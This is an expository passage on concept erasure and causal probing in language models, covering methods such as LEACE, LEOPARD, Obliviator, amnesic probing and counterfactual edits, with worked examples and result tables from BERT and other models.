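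He and colleagues prove that when w and z are associated, an erased state that keeps a linear signal for w cannot linearly guard z both in the whole population and within each value of w. Even a state that is fully independent of z can reveal z once w is known. For example, if w and z are independent and the state is their product, the state alone carries no information about z, but the state and w together determine z.

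They found such a leak in 19,237 chest X-rays. The feature to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung, and w was the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. After LEACE, probes still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the images' vectors added information to the diagnosis. The best attack without the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give, so comparing those two scores does not reveal the leak.

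After the erasure, linear probes' AUROC for the diagnosis also fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while an MLP probe's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, which sets the covariance with the feature to zero separately within each value of w. In the small example, it maps (w, z) to (w, 0.6w), so a probe can predict z only through w and is right 80 percent of the time. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE kept the linear AUROC for the diagnosis at 0.865, and the AUROC for the tube within each diagnosis was 0.767, about the same as after LEACE. TC-LEACE suits a researcher who wants to erase the stream's information about part of speech beyond what the word itself provides, while ordinary LEACE suits a claim about part of speech overall.

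An eraser that uses each example's true label can make the feature easier to predict. Suppose the state contains only w, so a probe can predict z with 80 percent accuracy. Subtracting the mean for each value of z gives w − 0.6z, which takes the four values in the table, so it determines z completely. LEACE uses labels for fitting, but its edit then depends only on the state, so by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about the feature. He and colleagues tested a published eraser that subtracts label-dependent means. It raised an MLP probe's AUROC for the chest tube within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited vectors.

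### A second classifier on top of the first

Linear guardedness can also fail when one classifier takes another's output as its input. Suppose the state x is 0 for nouns, and +2 or −2 with equal chance for verbs. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the state linearly guards part of speech. Suppose also that a classifier for another property gives the classes A, B and C the scores x, 1 and −x, then applies a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities. Class B gets a probability of 0.58 for nouns and 0.27 for verbs. A second classifier can then label every word correctly by answering "noun" when B has the highest probability and "verb" otherwise.

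*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) uses the same kind of construction in a proof. Its second predictor outputs one value of the erased feature when the first predicts a particular class, and the other value otherwise. Belrose and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the guarantee, because two classifiers stacked this way are no longer linear. A transformer stacks many nonlinear steps, so linear guardedness at one layer does not prevent the next layer from making the feature linearly readable again.

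### Early nonlinear erasers

Researchers first extended linear erasure with kernels. A kernel method in effect maps each state to a longer list of quantities, such as products of coordinates, and works with that list. For the product code, the list could be (x1, x2, x1·x2). The third entry is the feature, so linear erasure in this larger space gives (x1, x2, 0). A linear probe on the list now fails, but a nonlinear probe can multiply the first two entries to recover the feature.

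In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) identify this weakness in two earlier methods, kernelized concept erasure and kSAL, which guard only against linear probes in the larger space.

A probe with a different kernel can also detect information that the eraser's kernel missed. If the feature is the product of three independent coordinates, it has zero covariance with each coordinate and with each product of two coordinates. An eraser that uses only those quantities would change nothing, but a probe that can multiply three coordinates would recover the feature perfectly. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which erasers fitted with one kernel did not generalise well to other kernels.

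Another early approach trained an eraser against a nonlinear probe. The eraser learned to defeat that probe, but a new probe trained afterwards could often recover part of the feature. Two later methods, FaRM and KRaM, train an MLP to spread out states that share a value of the feature, so that they no longer form a recognisable group.

### Density matching with LEOPARD

Equal means still allow two classes to differ in every other respect. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead try to make the whole distribution of states the same for each value of the feature. They measure the remaining difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a similarity between two states:

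k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 as the distance between states grows. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first class, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the classes. With this kernel, the squared MMD is zero only if the two classes have identical distributions.

The product code has equal class means but a positive MMD. If σ² = 2, the average similarity is 0.57 between two random states from the same class and 0.37 between two from different classes. The squared MMD is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40.

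The method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the MMD while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. For the product code, it could keep x1 and delete x2, since neither coordinate reveals the product on its own. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that training sometimes left strong linear signals, so a second version applies a form of LEACE first.

They tested this version on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The states came from the last layer of BERT. After each erasure, they trained new MLP classifiers for both labels:

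| Erasure | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Description length for gender (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 2.7 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 236.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 211.8 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | 192.2 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | 193.5 |
| Random guess | 53.5% | 33.5% | – |

Going from 150 to 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by 1.8 points and profession accuracy by 11.4. The last column gives the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels to someone who has the states, including the bits needed to learn a probe. A higher number means the feature is harder to extract. By this measure FaRM erased gender best, although it left the highest probe accuracy of the four erasures. A single score may therefore not be enough to tell which eraser removed more.

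LEOPARD did less well on tweets in two dialects of English. Without erasure, probes identified the dialect with 88.0 percent accuracy and the sentiment with 75.8 percent. LEOPARD lowered these to 57.2 and 70.2 percent when it kept 15 dimensions. FaRM and KRaM both lowered dialect accuracy further, to 53.7 percent, while sentiment accuracy remained higher, at 73.9 percent. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the difference to LEOPARD's use of a linear projection, which may have to delete many dimensions to remove a feature that the model stores nonlinearly.

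### Minimising dependence

Akbari and colleagues use a related measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Linear guardedness requires that no coordinate of the state covaries with the feature. HSIC extends this to nonlinear functions of the state. It adds up the squared strengths of all the separate patterns of covariance between functions of the state and functions of the feature, and a kernel determines which functions count. The estimate from n examples is

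HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

where K contains the similarities between states, L the similarities between labels, and H subtracts the means. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian one above, and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the state and the feature are independent.

Their method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted feature while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original state high. The method then recombines the output to bring out the other information, and repeats both steps. If the researcher has labels for a task that the state should still support, the method can use them too.

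Akbari and colleagues tried several nonlinear probes after each round and reported the highest accuracy. They repeated the rounds until this accuracy was close to that of always guessing the most common value. On unmodified BERT states, without labels for another task, the best earlier method they tested left probe accuracy 8 to 12 points above chance, depending on the dataset. On states from BERT fine-tuned for a task, the gap was 12 to 14 points. They did not compare Obliviator with LEOPARD.

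Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep the HSIC penalty but preserve other information differently. Their encoder turns the state x into a vector e(x), and a decoder is trained to rebuild x from e(x) and the true value of the feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between e(x) and the feature. Since the decoder receives the feature separately, e(x) doesn't need to contain it.

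For the product code, the encoder could output x1 alone, which is independent of the product z, and the decoder can recover the other coordinate as x2 = z·x1. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and e(x) is truly independent of the feature, e(x) keeps as much information about the state as any vector independent of the feature can.

On Bias in Bios, they compared the two methods at similar levels of gender accuracy. The range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without profession labels, and all figures are approximate:

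| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

For BERT, both studies used the state at one special position, and for the other models they averaged the states over all token positions. The results may not apply to a single token in a middle layer.

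The encoder's output is also not a residual stream state, so later layers can't use it. To get a residual stream state back, a researcher could decode every e(x) with the same value of the feature, for example as if every word were a noun. The decoded states depend only on e(x), so they are independent of the feature if e(x) is. In a text-generation experiment, Simai and colleagues avoided replacing the whole state because reconstruction errors can build up. Instead, they added only the difference between two decoded versions to the original state. This leaves in place whatever the decoder failed to reconstruct, which may include traces of the feature.

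### Measuring damage to other features

When two features overlap, even a precise eraser may damage one while removing the other. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, provide a way to measure this. They give each feature a score m, which with log loss is an estimate of its usable information. The interference of feature i with feature j is then

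1 − (m_j after erasing i) / (m_j before erasing i)

If erasing tense lowers the score for part of speech from 1 bit to 0.8 bits, the interference is 0.2. Comparing this with a random edit that removes the same number of dimensions shows how much of the interference comes merely from losing dimensions.

Pont and Garth use these scores to train a transformation that separates the overlapping features before another method erases one of them. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup by an average of 21.89 points across several datasets and erasers. Linear probes could recover about as much of the erased feature with the transformation as without it, so the gain came from preserving task information rather than from removing the feature more completely.

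### Why failed probes do not establish independence

A state is independent of a feature only if no function of the state, however complex, predicts the feature better than a constant guess. An experiment can try only some of these functions. The results for KRaM suggest how much the choice of probes may matter. Saillenfest and Lemberger applied KRaM to BERT and measured 56.4 percent accuracy in predicting gender, 2.9 points above chance. On the same dataset and model, Akbari and colleagues took the best of several nonlinear probes and measured accuracy more than 8 points above chance for every earlier method they tested, including KRaM. The two groups may also have configured KRaM differently.

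Minimising HSIC or MMD doesn't guarantee independence, because the theorems require a value of exactly zero for the whole population, whereas training lowers an estimate from a finite sample and may stop early or settle on a poor solution. Akbari and colleagues also assume that any dependence is reasonably smooth. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their training may not reach the independence that their proof requires. In the worst case, a model could store a feature in encrypted form. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear probe from recovering a feature without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

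For many linguistic features, making the state completely independent of the feature would also destroy much of the state. The word "the" is always an article, so a state that reveals the word "the" also reveals its part of speech. An eraser can make the state independent of part of speech only by also hiding much about which word is present. The proof by Simai and colleagues does not cover part of speech, because it assumes that the feature is independent of everything the eraser should keep.

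Like other projections, LEOPARD usually leaves different texts with different states. The MLP probes' gender accuracy of 54.1 percent after LEOPARD therefore means only that they found almost no pattern that carried over to new biographies.

A researcher can test whether the probes would detect a hidden feature by planting a product code in the erased states, at about the strength of the remnant that the experiment needs to rule out, and training the same probes again. If the probes don't detect the planted code, their failure on the original states is only weak evidence that the feature was removed. Detecting it lets the researcher rule out a code of that form and strength, but the feature may still be present in a form that these probes can't learn.

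## Testing whether the model uses the feature

Probing alone can't establish that a model uses a feature. To find out, a researcher changes the feature in the residual stream, runs the remaining layers on the edited states, and compares the new predictions with the old ones. Even in an experiment with controls, the predictions can change when the model doesn't use the feature, or stay the same when it does.

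### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a procedure that combines erasure with two controls:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the feature is decodable at the chosen layer.
2. Erase the feature from the states at that layer. Elazar and colleagues used INLP and stopped when a new linear probe scored within one point of always guessing the most common label.
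3. Run the rest of the model on the edited states and compare its predictions with the original ones.
4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original states and repeat the comparison. If this does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the feature.
5. Attach the true label to each erased state, as a vector of 32 trainable numbers, and retrain the final prediction step. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure removed more than the feature.

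They applied the procedure to the last layer of BERT, whose states have 768 dimensions. The rest of the model is then only the step that turns a state into a score for each word. In the main experiment, the input included the word that BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was about 94 percent. Accuracy after each edit was:

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | After random removal | After restoring labels |
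|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entity | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Phrase start | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase end | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

A dependency label is a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. The fine part-of-speech scheme has 45 tags, and the coarse one has 12.

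The result for coarse part of speech looks like clear evidence that BERT uses it. Erasing it lowered accuracy from 94.12 to 61.92 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65 percent. In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, so BERT had to infer it from context. Erasing coarse part of speech then cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82 to 17 percent, but accuracy on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. This pattern fits the erased feature, because there are only a handful of determiners but thousands of nouns, so knowing the part of speech helps more in predicting a determiner. In the sentences they inspected, predictions of "and", "of" and "a" turned into "rotate", "say" and "final".

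Erasing information about phrase starts from BERT's last layer left accuracy at 94.21 percent, slightly above the original 94.00, although a probe could read this information well before it was erased. With the word hidden, however, erasing phrase starts at layers 5 and 7, or phrase ends at layer 6, lowered the accuracy of the final prediction. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and no longer use them in the last layer.

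The dependency result is much weaker than its large drop in accuracy suggests, because INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. Removing 738 random directions brought accuracy down to 12.31 percent, so the targeted removal could lower it little further. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.78 percent, so INLP had removed other information too. With the word hidden, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the space has, so some must have overlapped. The targeted and random removals each left accuracy at 4.67 percent in that case.

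Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a feature's probe accuracy and the effect of erasing it (p = 0.87). Named entities had the highest probe accuracy, but erasing them lowered the model's accuracy by only 10.9 points, compared with 87.1 for dependency labels, which had the lowest probe accuracy. However, with only six features, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The effect also depends on how many directions INLP removed, so Elazar and colleagues don't rank the features by importance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can find a feature the model doesn't use, since they were easy to probe at the last layer and erasing them there did not lower the model's accuracy.

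### Repeating the test with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for dependency labels and both kinds of part of speech. They compared INLP with LEACE and mean projection, both of which remove only one direction per class. Mean projection takes the difference between the mean state of each class and the mean of all other states, and projects out these differences. Word prediction accuracy was:

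| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |

In this repetition, INLP failed the random control for two of the three features, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the feature. The number of directions INLP removed, 779 for dependency labels and 765 for fine part of speech, is probably part of the reason. Random directions are almost never redundant, so removing 765 of them leaves only 3 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 779 leaves none. INLP's directions can overlap, so removing the same number may leave more of the state intact. The control therefore matches the number of directions removed but may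 not match the number of dimensions lost.

With mean projection and LEACE, all three features passed. Removing 12 to 45 random directions left accuracy above 93.7 percent, while erasing the feature always lowered it further. But erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by only 7.3 points with mean projection and 3.9 with LEACE, compared with 32.2 in the original study, so much of the original drop probably came from INLP removing other information. A smaller edit also leaves more nonlinear traces of the feature, so 3.9 points may underestimate how much the prediction depends on part of speech.

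Mean projection and LEACE both equalise the class means, but erasing dependency labels lowered performance by 14.6 points with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. The size of the drop depends on how the eraser changes the rest of the state, so it can't be used to measure the feature's importance.

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true labels, accuracy rose to between 96.6 and 96.8 percent after mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87.1 percent for dependency labels and 92.2 percent for fine part of speech after INLP. This supports their conclusion that the smaller edits are more precise. However, the control retrains the prediction step, and retraining may repair some of the damage even without the labels. Retraining on the erased states alone could measure this effect.

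The original data for named entities and phrase boundaries were not available, so this study doesn't retest the finding that BERT's last layer doesn't use phrase boundaries.

### A correlated feature that passes both controls

Erasing a feature can change the output of a model that never reads it. In the earlier example, the state is (w, z), where w and z are each +1 or −1 and agree 80 percent of the time. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model uses z, but the model reads only w. The model answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2w)), which is 0.88 when w = +1.

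LEACE erases z by mapping the state to (w − 0.6z, 0). When w = +1, the first coordinate becomes 0.4 if z = +1 and 1.6 if z = −1. The probability of "yes" falls to 0.69 in 80 percent of these cases and rises to 0.96 in the others. The output changes because LEACE had to alter w to remove the information w carried about z.

Neither control detects the mistake. If these two coordinates are part of a 768-dimensional state, a random direction contains on average 1/768 of the state's variance, and removing it would barely affect w. Restoring the label also recovers w exactly, because a retrained prediction step can add 0.6z to the first coordinate. Under amnesic probing, the researcher would therefore conclude that the model uses z.

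The random control is too lenient here because it matches only the number of directions. An eraser removes directions along which the classes differ, and these often contain far more variance than random ones. A stricter control would be a random edit of the same total size, or the erasure of an unrelated feature whose removal changes the states by a similar amount.

Even a stricter control can't separate two correlated features, so the researcher has to hold w fixed. TC-LEACE, which erases z within each value of w, maps the state to (w, 0.6w). The first coordinate doesn't change, so neither does the output, and the researcher correctly finds no evidence that the model uses z. To use this method, the researcher must already suspect w and have labels for it. The researcher could also change z to −z in each state while leaving w unchanged.

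### Setting the feature to another value

A counterfactual edit gives a feature a different value instead of erasing it. For example, in "the boy with the keys locks the door", a researcher could change the subject's number from singular to plural in the state from which the model predicts the verb. The model should then assign a higher probability to "lock" than to "locks".

Reversing a feature gives a more specific prediction than erasing it. If a model chooses between singular and plural verb forms by the subject's number, erasing the number should lower accuracy to about 50 percent, and reversing it should lower accuracy to about 0 percent. General damage to the state could easily make the model guess, but is unlikely to make it choose the wrong form every time.

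*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of edit on completeness, which is how fully an edit changes the target feature, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other features. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, as a score for probes.

To measure both quantities, Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes on unedited states, using texts that they had not used to construct the edits. Let P be the probabilities that such a probe gives to the values of the target feature after the edit, and let P* be the intended probabilities. The distance δ between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a counterfactual edit, P* gives the new value a probability of 1, and

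completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*)

For an erasure, P* gives each of the feature's k values a probability of 1/k, and

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · δ(P, P*)

The factor k/(k − 1) stretches the score so that it can reach 0. For another feature, let Q and Q′ be the validation probe's probabilities before and after the edit, and let m be the largest possible distance from Q. Then

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q, Q′)/m

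Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S). It is low if either score is low, so an edit that changes nothing has low reliability even if its selectivity is perfect.

Suppose the original subject is singular and, after an erasure, the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8. This probability is 0.3 away from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. A counterfactual edit that makes the probe give "plural" a probability of 0.9 has a completeness of 0.9. If both edits move the probabilities for another feature from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, then m is 0.7 and selectivity is 0.86. Reliability is 0.55 for the erasure and 0.88 for the counterfactual edit.

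Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences from Wikipedia in which the verb was hidden. The target feature was the number of the subject ("boy"). The other feature was the number of a noun between the subject and the verb ("keys"), which doesn't affect the verb in correct English. Because the two nouns often have the same number in natural text, the team balanced the validation probes' training data to make the two features independent. At the last layer, the best settings of each method gave these scores:

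| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

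AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP but moves each state to the side of the probes' decision boundaries that corresponds to the other value. The three nonlinear methods train an MLP probe and change the state, within a fixed limit, until the probe predicts the other value. RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal prevents linear probes from predicting the value. The study did not include LEACE.

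AlterRep and INLP share their probes, so the large difference in completeness must come from how each method uses them. Canby and colleagues suggest that erased states are unlike anything in the validation probes' training data. Every sentence with a singular subject has a plural counterpart, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number.

The completeness score for erasure also doesn't measure how much information remains. Suppose the validation probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.95 for every erased state. Its predictions then contain no information about the subject, but completeness is only 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. A new probe trained on the erased states would better test what information remains. The low scores for INLP and RLACE are therefore reason to suspect that the erased states are unnatural, but they don't prove that the subject's number survived. If the states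 are unnatural, later layers may react to that as well as to the missing feature.

The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep only in the last three. Reversing a feature in the middle of a network may therefore require a nonlinear edit, at least in BERT.

Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form 98.62 percent of the time. At most settings, AlterRep brought this close to zero, as expected if the prediction depended on the subject's number. But the edit changed the last layer's state, which may already contain the choice of verb. Since a singular subject almost always comes with a singular verb, a probe for the subject's number could equally be detecting the verb form that BERT is about to predict.

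### Editing the state through the output

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, make counterfactual edits without training a probe for the feature. Their method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), starts from a pair of words, such as "locks" and "lock". The margin is the score of the word they want minus the score of the word the model originally preferred:

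margin = logit("lock") − logit("locks")

HDMI computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the state, moves the state a small step along it, and repeats. At the last layer, the gradient at every step is the same vector d, the output weights for "lock" minus those for "locks". A step of size α raises the margin by α‖d‖². If d has length 2 and α is 0.1, each step adds 0.4, so eight steps reverse a margin of −3.

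On the agreement sentences that Canby and colleagues used, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.89 in the much smaller Pythia-70M. AlterRep scored 0.77 and 0.49. HDMI was less reliable on some sentences with a filler-gap dependency, where a word such as "who" stands for a phrase missing later in the sentence. In one of these tests on Llama, HDMI's edit also disturbed the other feature, which lowered its reliability to 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

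HDMI optimises the output directly, so a changed output is weak evidence that the model uses the feature. The same procedure could make the model prefer "banana" to "locks", whatever features it normally uses. The change in a separate probe's prediction of the subject's number is more informative. Checking the probe after changing the output reverses amnesic probing, which edits the feature and then checks the output. If the output and the probe's prediction change together, the direction that controls the verb overlaps with the direction that the probe reads. This doesn't show whether the probe is reading the subject's number or the upcoming verb.

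### Redundant copies and dropout probes

An edit may fail to change the output because the model uses a different copy of the feature. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, give the example of a state that contains two identical copies of a sentence's syntactic structure. A probe can predict the structure perfectly using only the second copy, so an edit guided by this probe changes only that copy. If the model uses only the first, its output stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use syntax.

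To test whether BERT has such redundancy, Tucker and colleagues split its 768-dimensional layer 4 states in half. They estimated the mutual information between a word's depth in the sentence's syntactic tree and each half, as well as the whole state. The estimates were about 3.2 bits for the first half, 3.8 for the second, and 3.9 for the whole state. Each half therefore contained most of the information they could find in the whole.

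Their remedy is to train the probe with dropout, which hides a random part of the state in each training batch. Suppose the state is (p, p), where p is +1 or −1, and a probe estimates p with a weighted sum. Without dropout, the weights (0, 1) and (½, ½) both give the exact answer. If training hides each coordinate half of the time, a probe that relies on one copy has a mean squared error of at least 1/2, while a probe with a weight of 2/3 on each copy has an error of 1/3. Dropout thus favours probes that use both copies, and an edit guided by such a probe changes both.

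Tucker and colleagues tested dropout probes on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Earlier work with ordinary probes had found no sign that this kind of model used syntax. They gave the model ambiguous inputs such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" and edited its states to favour one reading or the other. Edits made with ordinary probes had small or erratic effects, while those made with dropout probes moved the answer much further in the expected direction. The dropout probes were worse at predicting syntactic structure, so greater accuracy can't explain their larger effect.

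They also used the edits to supply the correct structure for difficult questions, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" This improved the model's answers. An improvement is stronger evidence that the model uses the feature than a drop in accuracy is, because accidental damage to other features would rarely help.

For two other versions of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, even edits made with dropout probes had almost no effect, never moving more than 1 percent of the probability. But on the ambiguous sentences, both models always answered that the second sentence follows from the first. The edits may have been too weak to overcome such a strong bias, so the result is only weak evidence that the models don't use syntax.

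Redundancy is less of a problem for erasers that search the whole state. In the example with (p, p), one round of INLP may remove only one copy, but the next round would find the other. LEACE removes both at once because the mean of each copy differs between the two values of p. Neither method removes a copy that is encoded nonlinearly, such as in a product code, or a copy at another token position.

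### A write that later layers no longer need

A second copy often arises when one component reads a feature and writes it in a new form, as happens in the small sorting models in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. Sorting depended on both attention layers in 17 of the 40 trained models examined for this test.

The models can't sort at all without the first attention block, but they need its write only until the first MLP block has read it and passed on what the later layers need. When the experimenters subtracted the write just after that read, each of the 17 models still made the same top prediction at 98.5 percent or more of the output positions, with an average of 99.9 percent.

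They then left the first MLP block's write in place for the second layer and subtracted it just before the final prediction. In 12 of the 17 models, at least 91 percent of the top predictions stayed the same. In the other five, only 2 to 47 percent did, so the final step depended directly on that write. Models trained on the same kind of task can therefore differ in which copies they use.

The models themselves don't remove either write. Subtracting the first write shows that later layers no longer need the original copy, although the information in it still determines the answer. A researcher who erased only this copy and saw no change would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use the information. The test also compares only top predictions, so the probabilities behind them may have shifted undetected.

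### When the output stays the same

An unchanged output is more convincing evidence that a model doesn't use a feature if the experimenter can show that the test would have detected an effect. Accuracy may miss small changes, because a model's first choice can stay the same while its probabilities change. Elazar and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(word) · log(P(word)/Q(word)), where P and Q are the predicted probabilities before and after an edit. The divergence was 3.21 after they erased coarse part of speech and 0.36 for the random control. For phrase starts, it was 0.01 for both the erasure and the control, so erasing them barely changed BERT's probabilities.

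The test inputs must also require the feature. When the input includes the word to be predicted, BERT can do well by copying it and may not need phrase boundaries. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase ends at the last layer lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.19 percent, while the random control lowered it to 57.27 percent. The difference is only about one point, but its direction is consistent with BERT using phrase ends. The main experiment had shown no such harm.

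A positive control can test whether an edit is strong enough. The experimenter could apply the same method to a feature the model is known to use, at the same layer and on similar text, and check whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the null result for the original feature may be due to the method.

### Features that linear probes can't read

Elazar and colleagues consider amnesic probing worthwhile only if a probe can first read the feature, because they assume that a model can't use information that the probe can't predict better than chance. This assumption is false for linear probes, which are the kind they use.

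The product code is a counterexample. Suppose the next MLP block computes z = x1·x2 with the two neurons described earlier, and the model then answers "yes" when z = +1 and "no" when z = −1. Linear probes find no usable information about z, and LEACE leaves the state, and therefore the output, unchanged. The first two steps of the procedure would suggest that z is absent, and the third would suggest that the model doesn't use it, even though the answer depends only on z.

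Counterfactual edits establish that the model uses the product of x1 and x2, not either coordinate alone. Changing the sign of x1 reverses z, and the answer changes every time. Changing the signs of both x1 and x2 leaves z as it was, and the answer stays the same.

The assumption can fail even at the last layer, where no MLP blocks remain, because the softmax is also nonlinear. In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, the softmax made the output depend on part of speech, even though the state linearly guarded that feature.

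If no function of a state gives any information about a feature, then no component that reads only that state can use the feature. But attention combines states from different positions, and two states can determine a feature together even if neither gives any information about it alone. So even if the best possible probe fails at one position, the model may still use the feature.

A separate question is how often trained language models use features that linear probes cannot detect at all. Canby and colleagues found that nonlinear edits worked better than linear ones in BERT's first nine layers, which suggests that BERT may store the subject's number less linearly there than in its last layers. A researcher should at least try a nonlinear probe, and a counterfactual edit based on it, before dropping a feature from the behavioural test because a linear probe has failed.

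## Checking whether later layers recover an erased feature

An edit changes the residual stream at one layer, but the later layers still run and write to it. A feature that no probe can read just after the edit may be readable again a layer or two later. In that case, an unchanged output doesn't mean that the model doesn't use the feature, because it may have used the recovered version.

To test for recovery, the experimenter probes the edited run layer by layer:

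1. Erase the feature at layer i, and train a new probe on the edited states to confirm that it fails.
2. Run the remaining layers on the edited states, and save the stream at every later layer j.
3. Train a fresh probe at each of those layers, because the model may write the feature in a new direction.
4. Compare each score with that of a fresh probe at layer j of the unedited model, and with the score after a random edit of similar size.

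The comparison in step 4 has to use layer j, not layer i, because a feature's decodability changes with depth even without an edit. Suppose guessing is 32 percent accurate, and the probe at layer j is 80 percent accurate on the edited run and 92 percent accurate on the unedited run. The model has then recovered (80 − 32)/(92 − 32), or 80 percent, of the probe's normal advantage over guessing. The random edit shows how much of the remaining loss any disturbance would cause. Self-repair, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also discusses, can still complicate the comparison.

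Recovery also proves that whatever a probe reads at layer j was still somewhere in the edited states. Later layers compute everything from the states at all positions, and by the data-processing inequality they can't create information about the input. The same argument applies when a model itself seems to remove a feature. Rizwan and colleagues found that the current token became less readable in the middle layers and then partly readable again, so the middle layers can't have removed it from every position.

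### Part of speech in BERT

Elazar and colleagues ran this test on BERT, using INLP to erase a feature at each layer in turn and linear probes to test for it at every later layer. They included coarse part of speech, named entities, phrase starts and phrase ends, and left out the two features that would have required removing too many dimensions.

When the input included the word itself, later layers largely recovered part-of-speech information after early erasures. Erasing it at any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by 5.72 to 12.69 points. Erasing it in the second part of the network lowered their accuracy by 16.57 to 46.39 points. In the unedited model's last layer, a probe scored 92.34 percent, while always guessing the most common tag scored 31.76 percent. By those figures, a loss of 12.69 points would leave 79 percent of the probe's advantage over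 guessing, and a loss of 46.39 points would leave 23 percent.

A late erasure also leaves fewer layers to recover the feature, since only one layer follows layer 11. Comparing scores at a fixed distance, such as two layers after each erasure, could help show whether BERT's later layers are worse at rebuilding part of speech or whether there are just fewer of them left to do it.

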